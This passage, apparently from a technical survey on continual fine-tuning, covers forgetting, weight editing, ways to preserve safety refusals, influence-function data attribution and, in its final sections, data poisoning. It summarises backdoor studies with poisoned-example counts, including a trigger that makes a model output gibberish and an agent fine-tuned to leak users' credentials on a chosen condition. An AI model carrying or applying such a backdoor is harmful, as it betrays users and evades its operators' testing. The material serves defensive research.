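Gradient overlap barely predicted actual forgetting (the correlation was 0.06), and text similarity did no better. An operator therefore can't rely on gradients measured before an update to predict which documents the model will forget. This result doesn't refute the rule, because the rule describes one small step from a known starting point, and these models took many steps on many examples.

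Predicting which old examples a model will forget can help reduce forgetting, even when the predictions are imperfect. When Jin and Ren corrected a series of errors in BART0, the model lost 9.3% of its earlier correct answers. Mixing random old examples into the training cut this to 5.8%, and mixing in examples predicted to be forgotten cut it to 1.6%. Using the examples that were actually forgotten would have cut it to 0.9%, but finding them requires rerunning the updated model on all the old data.

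### Damage that builds up

One correction may do almost no harm, even if a long series of them does a lot. In Jin and Ren's first study, after a single correction, the largest FLAN-T5 model got wrong an average of 0.03% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After a series of corrections, it got 4.4% of them wrong, even though the researchers used a learning rate ten times lower for the series.

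Research on editing facts directly in the weights shows what can happen over thousands of changes. Many editing methods treat one of the model's weight tables as a memory, in which an internal pattern for a subject acts as a key and retrieves information about that subject. To change a fact, the method looks for new weights that minimize

λ₁ × (squared error on the edited facts) + λ₂ × (squared error on existing knowledge)

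The two λ values set the balance between learning the edit and preserving everything else. The second term protects only a sample of what the model knows, but an ordinary gradient step has no such term.

By 2024, researchers had found that this protection often failed. A single edit with a method called ROME sometimes made a model collapse, leaving it unable to write sensible text. According to *KLOD* (2026), longer sequences of edits erased earlier edits and weakened reasoning and question answering. A revised version of ROME made collapse less likely. But *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that existing methods still either handle only simple facts or let the model degrade as edits accumulate.

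In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits in sequence to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Two leading methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed after about 2,000 edits, when the models lost both the edited facts and the ability to tell positive sentences from negative ones. When the researchers instead calculated all 10,000 edits together, the model still worked.

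Liu and colleagues then derived a way to get the same result from edits that arrive one at a time. Their method keeps a running summary of the keys for existing knowledge and all previous edits. After each new edit, it produces the same weights as a joint calculation over every edit so far, apart from rounding errors, which can build up. They also proved upper limits on the size of the edited weights. The limit grows linearly with the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods that only try to preserve them, and stays constant for the new method.

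Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) are much less optimistic in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. They found that editing the weights consistently damaged models' core abilities, and that simply retrieving the new facts and putting them in the prompt worked better in every condition they tested. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning, and a model could lose much of that ability and still correctly classify film reviews as positive or negative.

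Their explanation is that a model's internal states vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. In one layer of a Llama 3.1 model, the strongest direction was about 100 million times as strong as the weakest. An edit that adds the same amount to both would overwhelm the weakest direction while barely changing the strongest. This shows that weak directions are easy to distort, but not that the model needs them for anything important.

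A stable score can also be misleading. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. Accuracy fell sharply by 50 edits, and by 250 it was almost zero for two methods that fine-tune the weights. Two other methods looked more stable, mostly because they left unrelated answers unchanged, but they increasingly failed to make the requested edits.

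### The main remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is replay, in which the operator mixes some old examples into the new training data to counteract damage to old knowledge. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that keeping the model's predictions on that data close to the original ones works even better. Some forgetting remains because a model has limited capacity. Replay also requires the operator to store old data, which privacy rules may forbid. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) reports that replay almost eliminated forgetting in a model that manages computing systems, but cites this restriction as a reason to look for alternatives. Operators can partly get around the restriction by replaying text that the model itself generates, which resembles its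 original training data.

A weight penalty requires no old examples during the update. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It minimizes

loss on new data + Σᵢ (λ/2) × *F*ᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value and θᵢ,old is its value before the update. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty makes it hard to change weights that matter to the old task and leaves the rest free to change.

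In the two-weight example, EWC learns the new fact without changing the old output. The old input (1, 0) depends only on the first weight, so the penalty holds that weight at 1 while the second moves to −1. But EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it can block harmless changes. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the old input is (1, 1), with output 1. The new input is (1, −1), with target 1. Moving the weights to (1, 0) would produce the new target and keep the old output at 1, because the rise in one weight cancels the fall in the other on the old input. EWC still penalizes both movements. With λ = 2 and squared-error loss, it stops at (0.75, 0.25), where the output for the new input is only 0.5.

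An operator can undo an update by removing its adapter, as long as nobody has merged it into the model. But while the adapter is active, it can change old answers as any other update can. Using a separate adapter for each task avoids interference between tasks, but the number of adapters keeps growing and the system must select the right one. LoRA's small size limits the damage somewhat, but the model also learns less, as Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in their 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

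On-policy training, which the reinforcement learning experiments used, trains the model on answers it has just generated. These answers are already fairly likely under the model, so training can often improve its performance without changing it much. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than training on supplied answers, even when both methods did equally well on the new task. However, generating and scoring many answers at every step takes extra computing. On-policy training also can't reward a correct answer that the model never produces, so it is a poor way to teach an unfamiliar fact.

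### Do the remedies preserve refusals?

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested how well several of these remedies preserve a model's refusals of dangerous requests. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Then they fine-tuned the model on ordinary mathematics, film-review or programming data. Every run used LoRA, so the runs without any of these remedies show that an adapter alone does little to protect refusals.

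The table gives the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled after fine-tuning, along with its score on the new task.

| Method | Unsafe, after mathematics | Mathematics score | Unsafe, after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
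| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

DER is a form of replay that stores old requests together with the original model's raw scores for each possible token, then trains the model to reproduce those scores. LwF stores no old examples and instead keeps the model's internal states on the new data close to what they were. A-GEM checks the gradient on stored safety examples at each step. If it opposes the new gradient, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

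new gradient − [(new gradient · safety gradient) ÷ (safety gradient · safety gradient)] × safety gradient

The resulting update is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a small step no longer raises the safety loss. Springer and colleagues argue that such first-order rules can fail because the training path bends toward safety-sensitive directions. A-GEM repeats its check at every step, which may be why it did well here.

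EWC did worse than everything else in the table except training with no protection. After the mathematics training, the model still fulfilled nearly half of the unsafe requests, and after the programming training, it had learned less than half as much as the unprotected model's score suggests was possible. A different λ might have given a better balance, but no value of λ could make the penalty account for how weights compensate for one another.

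The researchers also made the task harder by replacing a tenth of the new data with harmful examples. After mathematics training, the model fulfilled 2.3% of unsafe requests with DER, 2.7% with LwF and 16.6% with A-GEM. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the rate was 3.5% with DER but 55.6% with LwF. DER also needed few stored examples. With a tenth of the data harmful, storing 50 examples instead of 250 raised its rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. That fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a single refusal can repair much of the damage.

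DER made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. In the test with a tenth of the data harmful, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% with no protection. An operator who measured only unsafe answers would choose DER without noticing the extra refusals. DER also reduced unsafe answers on two other models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, cutting the share of unsafe requests fulfilled from about 80% to 7.1% and 4.0%, respectively.

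### A factory that can't keep its old data

Forgetting is also a practical concern outside language models. Bosch, the engineering company, uses machine learning for predictive maintenance, which means spotting signs that a machine will need attention before it fails. Machines keep producing new sensor data, but a factory may be unable to store all the old data because of its volume or rules about its use. In that case, it can't use ordinary replay, which mixes stored old data into new training.

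Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, used the trained model as a substitute for the missing data. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel had described the method in a 2024 paper with the same main title. It relies on a mathematical result that the weights of certain neural networks end up close to a weighted sum of the gradients for their training examples. The method starts with random inputs and adjusts them until their gradients add up to approximately the model's weights. The adjusted inputs resemble the old training data, and the operator mixes them with the new data.

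The researchers tested this on data from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch, on streaming machine data, and on public datasets, and they report large improvements throughout. The theory behind the method covers fairly simple classifiers and excludes some standard network components, so the results don't show that anyone could recover a language model's training data this way. But if a model's weights are enough to reconstruct something close to the old data, a company that deletes records to protect confidential information doesn't fully remove what was in them.

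## Can influence functions tell which example caused a change?

The forecasts in the previous section predict which old answers a new example will damage. An engineer who finds a fault in an updated model has to work backwards, from the changed answer to the example that changed it. Researchers call this data attribution. The most direct approach is to repeat the update without each example in turn, but an update with 10,000 examples would then need 10,000 extra training runs. An influence function estimates the results of all those runs from one trained model. The estimates can narrow the search considerably, but the direct tests so far don't justify blaming a single example based only on its estimated influence.

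### Deriving the estimate

Suppose training has found the weights that minimize the average loss over *n* examples. The average gradient at those weights is zero. If we remove one example, *z*, the others leave a gradient of −1/*n* times the gradient of *z*'s loss. The weights must then move until the gradient is zero again.

How far they move depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian, *H*, is a table that gives the change in each entry of the average gradient when each weight moves slightly. Moving the weights by Δ changes the average gradient by about *H* × Δ, so the movement that restores the balance is

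Δ ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(*z*) is the gradient of *z*'s loss, and *H*⁻¹, the inverse Hessian, undoes multiplication by *H*. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of the loss on a test question gives the influence function:

change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(test) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

The factor 1/*n* is the example's share of the average loss, and *g*(*z*) gives the direction and strength of its pull on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same pull moves the weights 100 times as far in the second, because the other examples do little to hold them in place there. The test gradient then picks out the part of the movement that affects the test loss. A positive result means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example had been helping. Some attribution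 methods leave out the inverse Hessian, which gives the gradient overlap described earlier.

A very small model shows how accurate the estimate can be. Take ten numbers with a mean of 5, one of which is 14. The model is a single weight θ, with a loss of ½(θ − *x*)² on each number *x*. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 5. The gradient for 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore estimates that removing 14 changes θ by (1/10) × (−9) = −0.9, to 4.1. The exact answer is 4.0, since the other nine numbers add up to 36. The estimated change is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all ten numbers, although only nine remain. With 1,000 numbers, it would fall short by only 0.1% of the change.

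The loss on a test number is harder to estimate. If the test number is 6, the formula predicts that its loss will rise by 0.9, but it rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The prediction is too low mainly because the formula approximates the test loss with a straight line.

### Why neural networks break the derivation

Training a neural network violates most of these assumptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the derivation needs a true minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. A network's non-convex loss is flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse, and curves downward in others, so the formula can move the weights the wrong way. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the average gradient is not zero and further training would have moved the weights even if the example had stayed in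 the data.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with 124 million weights, it has about 15 quadrillion entries. Practical methods therefore approximate it from the training examples' gradients, which they often compress first, and treat each layer separately. They also use damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction so that the approximation has an inverse. Damping can change the answer a lot. If the true curvature in some direction is 0.001 and the constant is 0.1, the predicted movement in that direction is about 100 times too small.

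In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and colleagues found that the usual influence estimate is a poor predictor of retraining without the example but a good predictor of a different experiment. That experiment starts from the finished model and reduces the example's weight in the loss, while penalizing changes to the model's other predictions and to its parameters. The result is an existing model adjusted to depend less on the example, which could be quite different from a model that had never seen it.

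The derivation also ignores the differences between random seeds, which are often much larger than the effect of removing one example.

### Following an example through one training run

Some methods avoid the assumption of a single minimum by following the actual sequence of steps. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask what would have happened if an example had been missing from the batch at step *s* and every other batch had stayed the same. Under plain gradient descent, the weights right after that step would have differed by η*ₛ* × *g*(*z*), where η*ₛ* is the learning rate. Each later step *k* multiplies the difference by about (1 − η*ₖHₖ*), where *Hₖ* is the Hessian of that step's batch. The estimate is therefore

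change in final test loss ≈ η*ₛ* × *g*(test) · [product of (1 − η*ₖHₖ*) over all later steps] *g*(*z*)

The product of the curvature and the learning rate determines how long the effect lasts. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes 1% of the difference, so 37% remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. In a flat direction the difference doesn't fade, and where the loss curves downward it grows.

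An ordinary influence function uses only the final weights, so it gives two copies of an example the same score even if one was in the first batch and the other in the last. The step-by-step version can score them differently. It also shows how later data can reduce an example's influence. In a case described by Wang and colleagues, the influence of an early text about quantum computing shrinks if many similar texts follow and persists if few do.

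In a test of the method on a model with 410 million weights, the examples seen very early in training had a large influence on the final model. Influence then stayed low for a long time and rose gradually toward the end. Carefully choosing the data only during the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of choosing it throughout. For continual fine-tuning, the rise toward the end probably matters more than the early peak.

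### Early tests on language models

Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2020 that influence functions often failed to predict the effect of retraining a network without one example. Results on language models were also poor at first. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. They then checked whether three influence methods, given a harmful answer, ranked a harmful training example first.

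The methods succeeded 82.5–95% of the time when half of the training examples were harmful. When only 20 of 250 were harmful, the success rate fell to 0.1–7.3% for Llama 2 and 10.0–21.2% for Mistral. Picking an example at random would have worked 8% of the time, so all three methods did worse than chance on Llama 2. Yet the harmful examples as a group had clearly caused the behavior. Training on the mixture raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 fulfilled from 0.24% to about 90%, while training on harmless examples alone barely changed it.

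A simpler method, which looked for training examples that produced similar internal states in the model, ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time. It was also better at finding examples with the same planted trigger as a test question. Li and colleagues attributed the failures of influence functions to errors in approximating the Hessian, to fine-tuning that may not have reached a minimum, and to the definition itself, since a large change in the weights need not change what the model does. The last explanation is consistent with the single-exposure experiment, in which the weights moved far apart while the effect of the text faded.

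### Calculating the exact derivative

The strongest results so far come from MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in April 2025. It calculates exactly how a measurement of the finished model would respond to a tiny change in each example's importance weight. It works backward through the whole training run. At each step, it records how much that batch's examples contributed to the measurement, then calculates how the measurement depends on the model's state before that step. Unlike Wang and colleagues' method, it doesn't need an approximate Hessian, and it works with optimizers such as Adam.

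MAGIC still has to extrapolate along a straight line, because removing an example reduces its importance weight all the way from 1 to 0. Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by removing random sets of examples, retraining with all other randomness fixed, and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image classifier, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20% of it, because it had to extrapolate further.

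MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each measurement, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor for one prediction by the small image classifier, and would be impractical for thousands of predictions by a large model. The result of training must also change smoothly when the importance weights change slightly, which doesn't happen in many standard setups. Training normally for a few hundred steps before the attributed part begins often fixes this, so fine-tuning a pretrained model should be a fairly favorable case.

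Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation needed for large sets of questions. One backward pass can handle any weighted sum of questions, so by choosing the sums well, they estimated the influence of every training example on 500 questions from 100 backward passes, each paired with a forward pass. The correlation was 0.45 for an image classifier and 0.55 for a small language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 when every question had its own pass.

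An engineer may not need separate scores for all 500 questions. If the fault is a drop in the average score on a safety test, one full-accuracy pass is enough to find the examples that raised the average loss, because that average is a weighted sum of the losses on the individual questions.

### Attribution for models with billions of weights

Methods for larger models usually calculate each training example's gradient once, then compress and store it. To answer a question, they only need to compare the question's gradient with the stored ones. But the stored gradients take up a lot of space, and reading them takes most of the time. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes them much smaller by keeping only the strongest few directions of each compressed gradient, which also lets it start with less compressed gradients.

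One test on GPT-2 small removed random halves of the training data, retrained the model, and compared each method's predictions with the results. LoRIF reached a correlation of 0.34 using 511 gibibytes of storage, and 0.14 using 4.1. Simple gradient overlap reached 0.06. An older method called EK-FAC, which recalculates the training gradients for each batch of questions, reached 0.39 but took 20 hours to score 487 questions, compared with under five minutes for LoRIF. Matching internal states, which had been so good at finding harmful examples, reached only 0.01. It finds examples that resemble an answer, which helps when the examples responsible resemble the fault they cause. The ordinary-looking datasets from earlier, whose side effects even specialists struggled to predict, would be much harder for it.

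The largest tests covered fine-tuning data for OLMo 3, with 7 billion weights, and Apertus, with 70 billion. Preparing the gradients of 2.2 million examples for OLMo took about 72 hours on one graphics processor. Preparing those of 3.8 million examples for Apertus took up to 200 hours on two processors. Scoring 1,000 questions then took about 8 minutes for OLMo and 14 for Apertus.

Retraining models of this size repeatedly is impractical, so Li and colleagues checked LoRIF's accuracy by training each model for one more step on the examples with the highest LoRIF scores and measuring how much more likely the model became to give the answer in question. The increase was 0.99% on OLMo and 0.39% on Apertus, about twice the increase with an earlier method. This shows that the examples can teach the model the answer, but not that they caused the model to give it originally.

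Stored gradients are also computed for a single checkpoint. An operator who updates a model every day would have replaced OLMo's checkpoint before the 72 hours had passed. Covering only the examples in the latest update would be much faster. At the rate for OLMo, 10,000 examples would take about 20 minutes. But this would not explain a fault that began in an earlier update.

### Removing one example is a different test

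A method that predicts the effect of removing a random subset may still be wrong about one example. In the ResNet-9 test, 1% of the data was 500 images. If their effects are independent and similar in size, the combined effect typically varies by about √500, or 22 times the effect of one image. A correlation of 0.96 leaves a typical error of about 28% of that variation, or about six times the effect of one image. This estimate is rough, and the error should shrink as fewer images are removed, but removing 500 images at once doesn't test how accurate the method is for one.

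The same calculation gives a more encouraging result for Chen and colleagues' language model. They fine-tuned it on 2,048 passages, so removing 1% took out only about 20. With a correlation of 0.995, the typical error is less than half the effect of one passage. This is the best indirect evidence that an exact derivative could work for single examples in a small update, but it comes from only one small model with every source of randomness fixed.

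Li and colleagues tested how well LoRIF predicts the effect of removing a single passage. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 1,024 passages for three passes through the data, then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for 2,550 runs in total. Within each seed, the runs had the same starting weights and the same batches, except that one batch had seven passages instead of eight. They then averaged the real and predicted effects over the seeds and compared them on 487 test passages.

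The average rank correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the earlier method. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means LoRIF would correctly pick the more helpful of two training passages about 64% of the time, versus 50% for a coin toss. Some of the error may come from noise that remained in the real effects after 50 runs. But an engineer usually has only one run, so their scores would probably be less reliable than these averages.

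| Method and model | What researchers removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, ResNet-9 | Random 1%, or 500 images | 0.96 |
| MAGIC, Gemma-2B | Random 1% | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, small language model | Random 1%, or about 20 passages | 0.995 |
| LoRIF, GPT-2 small | Random half of the data | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, GPT-2 small | One passage, averaged over 50 seeds | 0.40 |

LoRIF did find groups of passages that affected the model's predictions. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed the 128 highest-scoring passages for a question from a set of 232,585. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, rose by 0.87 on the test passage. When they removed the 128 lowest-scoring passages instead, it fell by 0.07. The experiment covered only ten test passages, but it suggests that an engineer should treat a high score as a reason to inspect a group of examples.

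### Are the high-scoring examples relevant?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring sentences were related to the behavior. They chose four grammatical features and a set of facts, and removed the sentences containing each one from the training data. They trained one small model on all the data and another on the reduced data. If only the first model had learned the feature, they checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences.

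How well influence functions worked depended on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the right feature. For words such as "himself", at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, the best figures were 35% in one collection of text and 26% in another. These scores came from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" with "The boy hurt herself". For some features, the correct sentence alone was not enough, and an engineer investigating a real fault may not know the correct version.

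Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still related to the question. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could support "The boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these partial matches may have helped. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy by less than four points on average, so the models must have gotten many of the answers from elsewhere.

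Others probably scored highly because they were short. The researchers had scaled all gradients to the same magnitude, which gives each word in a very short text more weight. About 22% of the high-scoring texts for Wikipedia facts were fragments without a full verb, such as a dateline with the name of a city. An engineer who read only the highest-scoring examples could therefore find a plausible explanation that had little to do with the fault.

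### Influence when training is random

One response to seed noise is to study the distribution of models that training could produce, instead of a single retrained model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a random draw from this distribution. Removing an example shifts the distribution slightly. In their view, the poor results for single removals don't prove that influence functions are wrong, because a small shift is hard to see without many runs.

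An example can also affect how much models vary between training runs. In a small demonstration of fitting curves to a set of points, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbor shifted the average modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. An operator who trains each update once should care about both effects, because an example that causes a serious fault in one run out of ten may barely change the average.

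Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that influence functions can be useful even when the loss is not convex. If training lasts long enough and the learning rate shrinks suitably, the step-by-step estimate approaches the ordinary influence function, except for movement in flat directions. In a small experiment, the two estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9. A short update, or a series of updates at a constant learning rate, doesn't meet these conditions, so the step-by-step estimate is safer in those cases.

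*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) shows why average effects are not enough to rank examples. Removing one example might always raise accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effects are the same, but the first example matters more to someone who will train once, and the second matters more to someone who will train many times and keep the best model.

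Their alternative is to ask how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with the example from models trained without it. They express the answer as the distance μ between two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. If μ is 0, the test can do no better than guessing. If μ is about 3.3, it can correctly identify 95% of each kind of model. Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. Panda and colleagues instead compare the gradients of batches with and without the example at many points during one run, using a second model to remove shared trends.

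They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 with a negative slant on Joe Biden. More than 60% of the slanted examples were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with 44% for a method that uses only averages. The scores also varied less between seeds. Still, an engineer who read only the top fifth would miss over a third of the slanted examples.

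An example's score can depend on when the model saw that example. Panda and colleagues treat this dependence as a defect, while Wang and colleagues treat it as part of what the score should measure. Wang and colleagues' kind of score suits an engineer tracing a fault in one released model, and Panda and colleagues' kind suits an engineer choosing examples for future updates.

### Running the update twice

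When an update is small, an engineer can measure a suspect example's effect directly by returning to the checkpoint from before the update and rerunning the update without that example, keeping the same seed and batches. If the fault disappears, the example made a difference in that run. This measures the counterfactual effect without a Hessian or a linear approximation.

In their 2,550-run test, Li and colleagues deleted each passage from its original batch without moving any others, and turned off features that would have introduced new randomness. To test an example this carefully, an operator must have saved the old checkpoint, the optimizer's running averages, the seed and the exact order of the data. Without these, the operator can still compare runs with and without the example, but the difference will include ordinary seed noise.

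Testing one suspect with one seed means comparing a run that leaves it out with a run that includes it. This takes only one extra run if the released model can serve as the run that includes it, but the number of runs rises quickly with more suspects and seeds. If an update takes 20 minutes, testing ten suspects with five seeds requires 50 runs that each leave out one suspect and five complete runs, or about 18 hours on one machine. It therefore makes sense to choose the suspects with an influence method first. For one measurement, MAGIC would need as much compute as three to five runs to score every example in the update.

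An engineer who doesn't suspect any particular example could instead remove half the examples, see whether the fault persists, and keep halving the set that contains the cause. This would find one example among 10,000 in about 14 rounds, but only if a single example is responsible and its effect doesn't depend on the rest of the data. In the experiment with archaic bird names, adding ordinary examples made the unwanted persona much stronger, so removing them could have made the fault disappear even with the archaic names still in the data.

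A single pair of runs can also mislead, since a fault may disappear only because changing one batch slightly altered the rest of training. As in the single-exposure study, the engineer can reduce this risk by replacing the suspect example instead of deleting it, here with a harmless one of similar length. Repeating the comparison with other seeds shows whether the effect is consistent. If the difference between paired runs varies by twice its average size, detecting it reliably takes about 30 pairs.

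If two examples are near-duplicates, removing only one may change nothing, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that neither caused the fault. It is safer to remove all similar examples together, then test them separately if the fault disappears.

The method also becomes less practical as time passes, because the engineer has to rerun every later update and the two versions of the model have more time to diverge. If the later examples came from users or the model itself, removing the suspected example might have changed them too, so rerunning the old data may not show what would have happened without it.

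## How few deliberately chosen examples can plant a specific behavior?

If an engineer traces a fault to a handful of examples, someone may have planted them on purpose. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes attacks that make a model worse in general from targeted poisoning, which produces a specific result. That result may be a wrong answer to one chosen input or a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, its ordinary test scores barely change.

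Successful attacks have used anywhere from one example to about half a million. The number depends mostly on what the attacker wants the model to do and how the developer trains it.

### One image, one mistake

The smallest attack uses one altered training photo and comes from work on image classifiers. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), the attacker chooses one picture that the finished classifier should get wrong, such as a photo of a fish. The attacker then alters a photo of a dog so that the network's internal state for it nearly matches its state for the fish. The change is so slight that anyone checking the data would still see an ordinary dog and correctly label it "dog". The attack deliberately exploits gradient overlap, so training the network to call the altered photo a dog also pushes it toward calling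 the fish a dog.

Shafahi and colleagues tried the attack on 1,099 target pictures, each time adding one altered photo to about 1,800 ordinary ones. It worked every time, and accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. An earlier attack based on influence functions had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

This perfect score came from a setting that favored the attacker. The developer started with a pretrained network and retrained only its last layer, so the internal states that the attacker had matched could not change. That layer had more weights than there were training pictures, so it could fit all of them, including the altered photo. The attacker also had to know the pretrained network. Training made 100 passes over the pictures, so it used the one altered photo 100 times.

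When the researchers retrained all of a smaller network, a single altered picture failed. The early layers learned to process the picture differently, so the network's internal representation of it moved back among those of ordinary pictures in its class, away from the target's. With 50 altered pictures, each carrying a faint trace of the target, the attack worked about 60% of the time. It worked more often on unusual targets. In another pair of classes, it succeeded 70% of the time on targets that the network already found hard to classify and 53% of the time on random ones.

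Later work removed some of the restrictions. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) described correctly labeled poisoned examples that worked on networks the attacker had never seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended such attacks to networks trained from scratch.

### The same 250 documents for small and large models

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish when a trigger is present, at every model size they tested. They pretrained 72 models, the smallest with 600 million weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, without adding more poisoned documents to match. The trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 was already enough for visibly broken text.

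Souly and colleagues also trained a different behavior, switching from English to German, by continuing the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. More were needed when many were packed into the same batch. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps to learn the behavior, and examples in the same batch share a step.

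The fine-tuning experiments matter more for continual fine-tuning. In them, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, using one pass through datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Dataset size made little difference. According to a formula fitted to the results, reaching an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smallest dataset and about 34 in the largest. Other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but the number of poisoned examples needed clearly grew far less than the hundredfold increase in data.

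GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, learned to switch to German from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, again at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

Souly and colleagues did not pretrain models with more than 13 billion weights or test complex behaviors, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions. They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly warns that making a model write gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak private data.

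### Why the count and the share give different pictures of risk

Earlier studies usually described poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would have been about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are safer because the attacker has to write more documents. But if it needs a fixed number of documents, more training data makes the poison harder to find without adding to the attacker's work.

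The difference also matters when an operator collects more data from the same sources. Suppose one example in 10,000 is malicious, and all the malicious examples teach the same behavior. An update with 100,000 examples contains 10 malicious ones, and an update with 3 million contains 300. The malicious share is the same in both, but only the larger update contains as many malicious examples as the successful attacks used.

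Clean data dilutes poison less than one might expect. In the fine-tuning runs, the batch size stayed the same as the dataset grew, so extra clean examples added more steps without shrinking the poisoned examples' share of their own batches. Those extra steps never involved the trigger, so they were unlikely to undo what the model had learned about it.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a more complicated behavior. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to act as an agent that leaked the user's credentials under a chosen condition. Across 161 runs, the backdoor never became reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Success became common with about 1,000 or more.

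Near that threshold, four runs with the same mix of data but different random seeds reached success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Their training losses differed by no more than 0.007, so an operator watching the loss would have seen nothing unusual.

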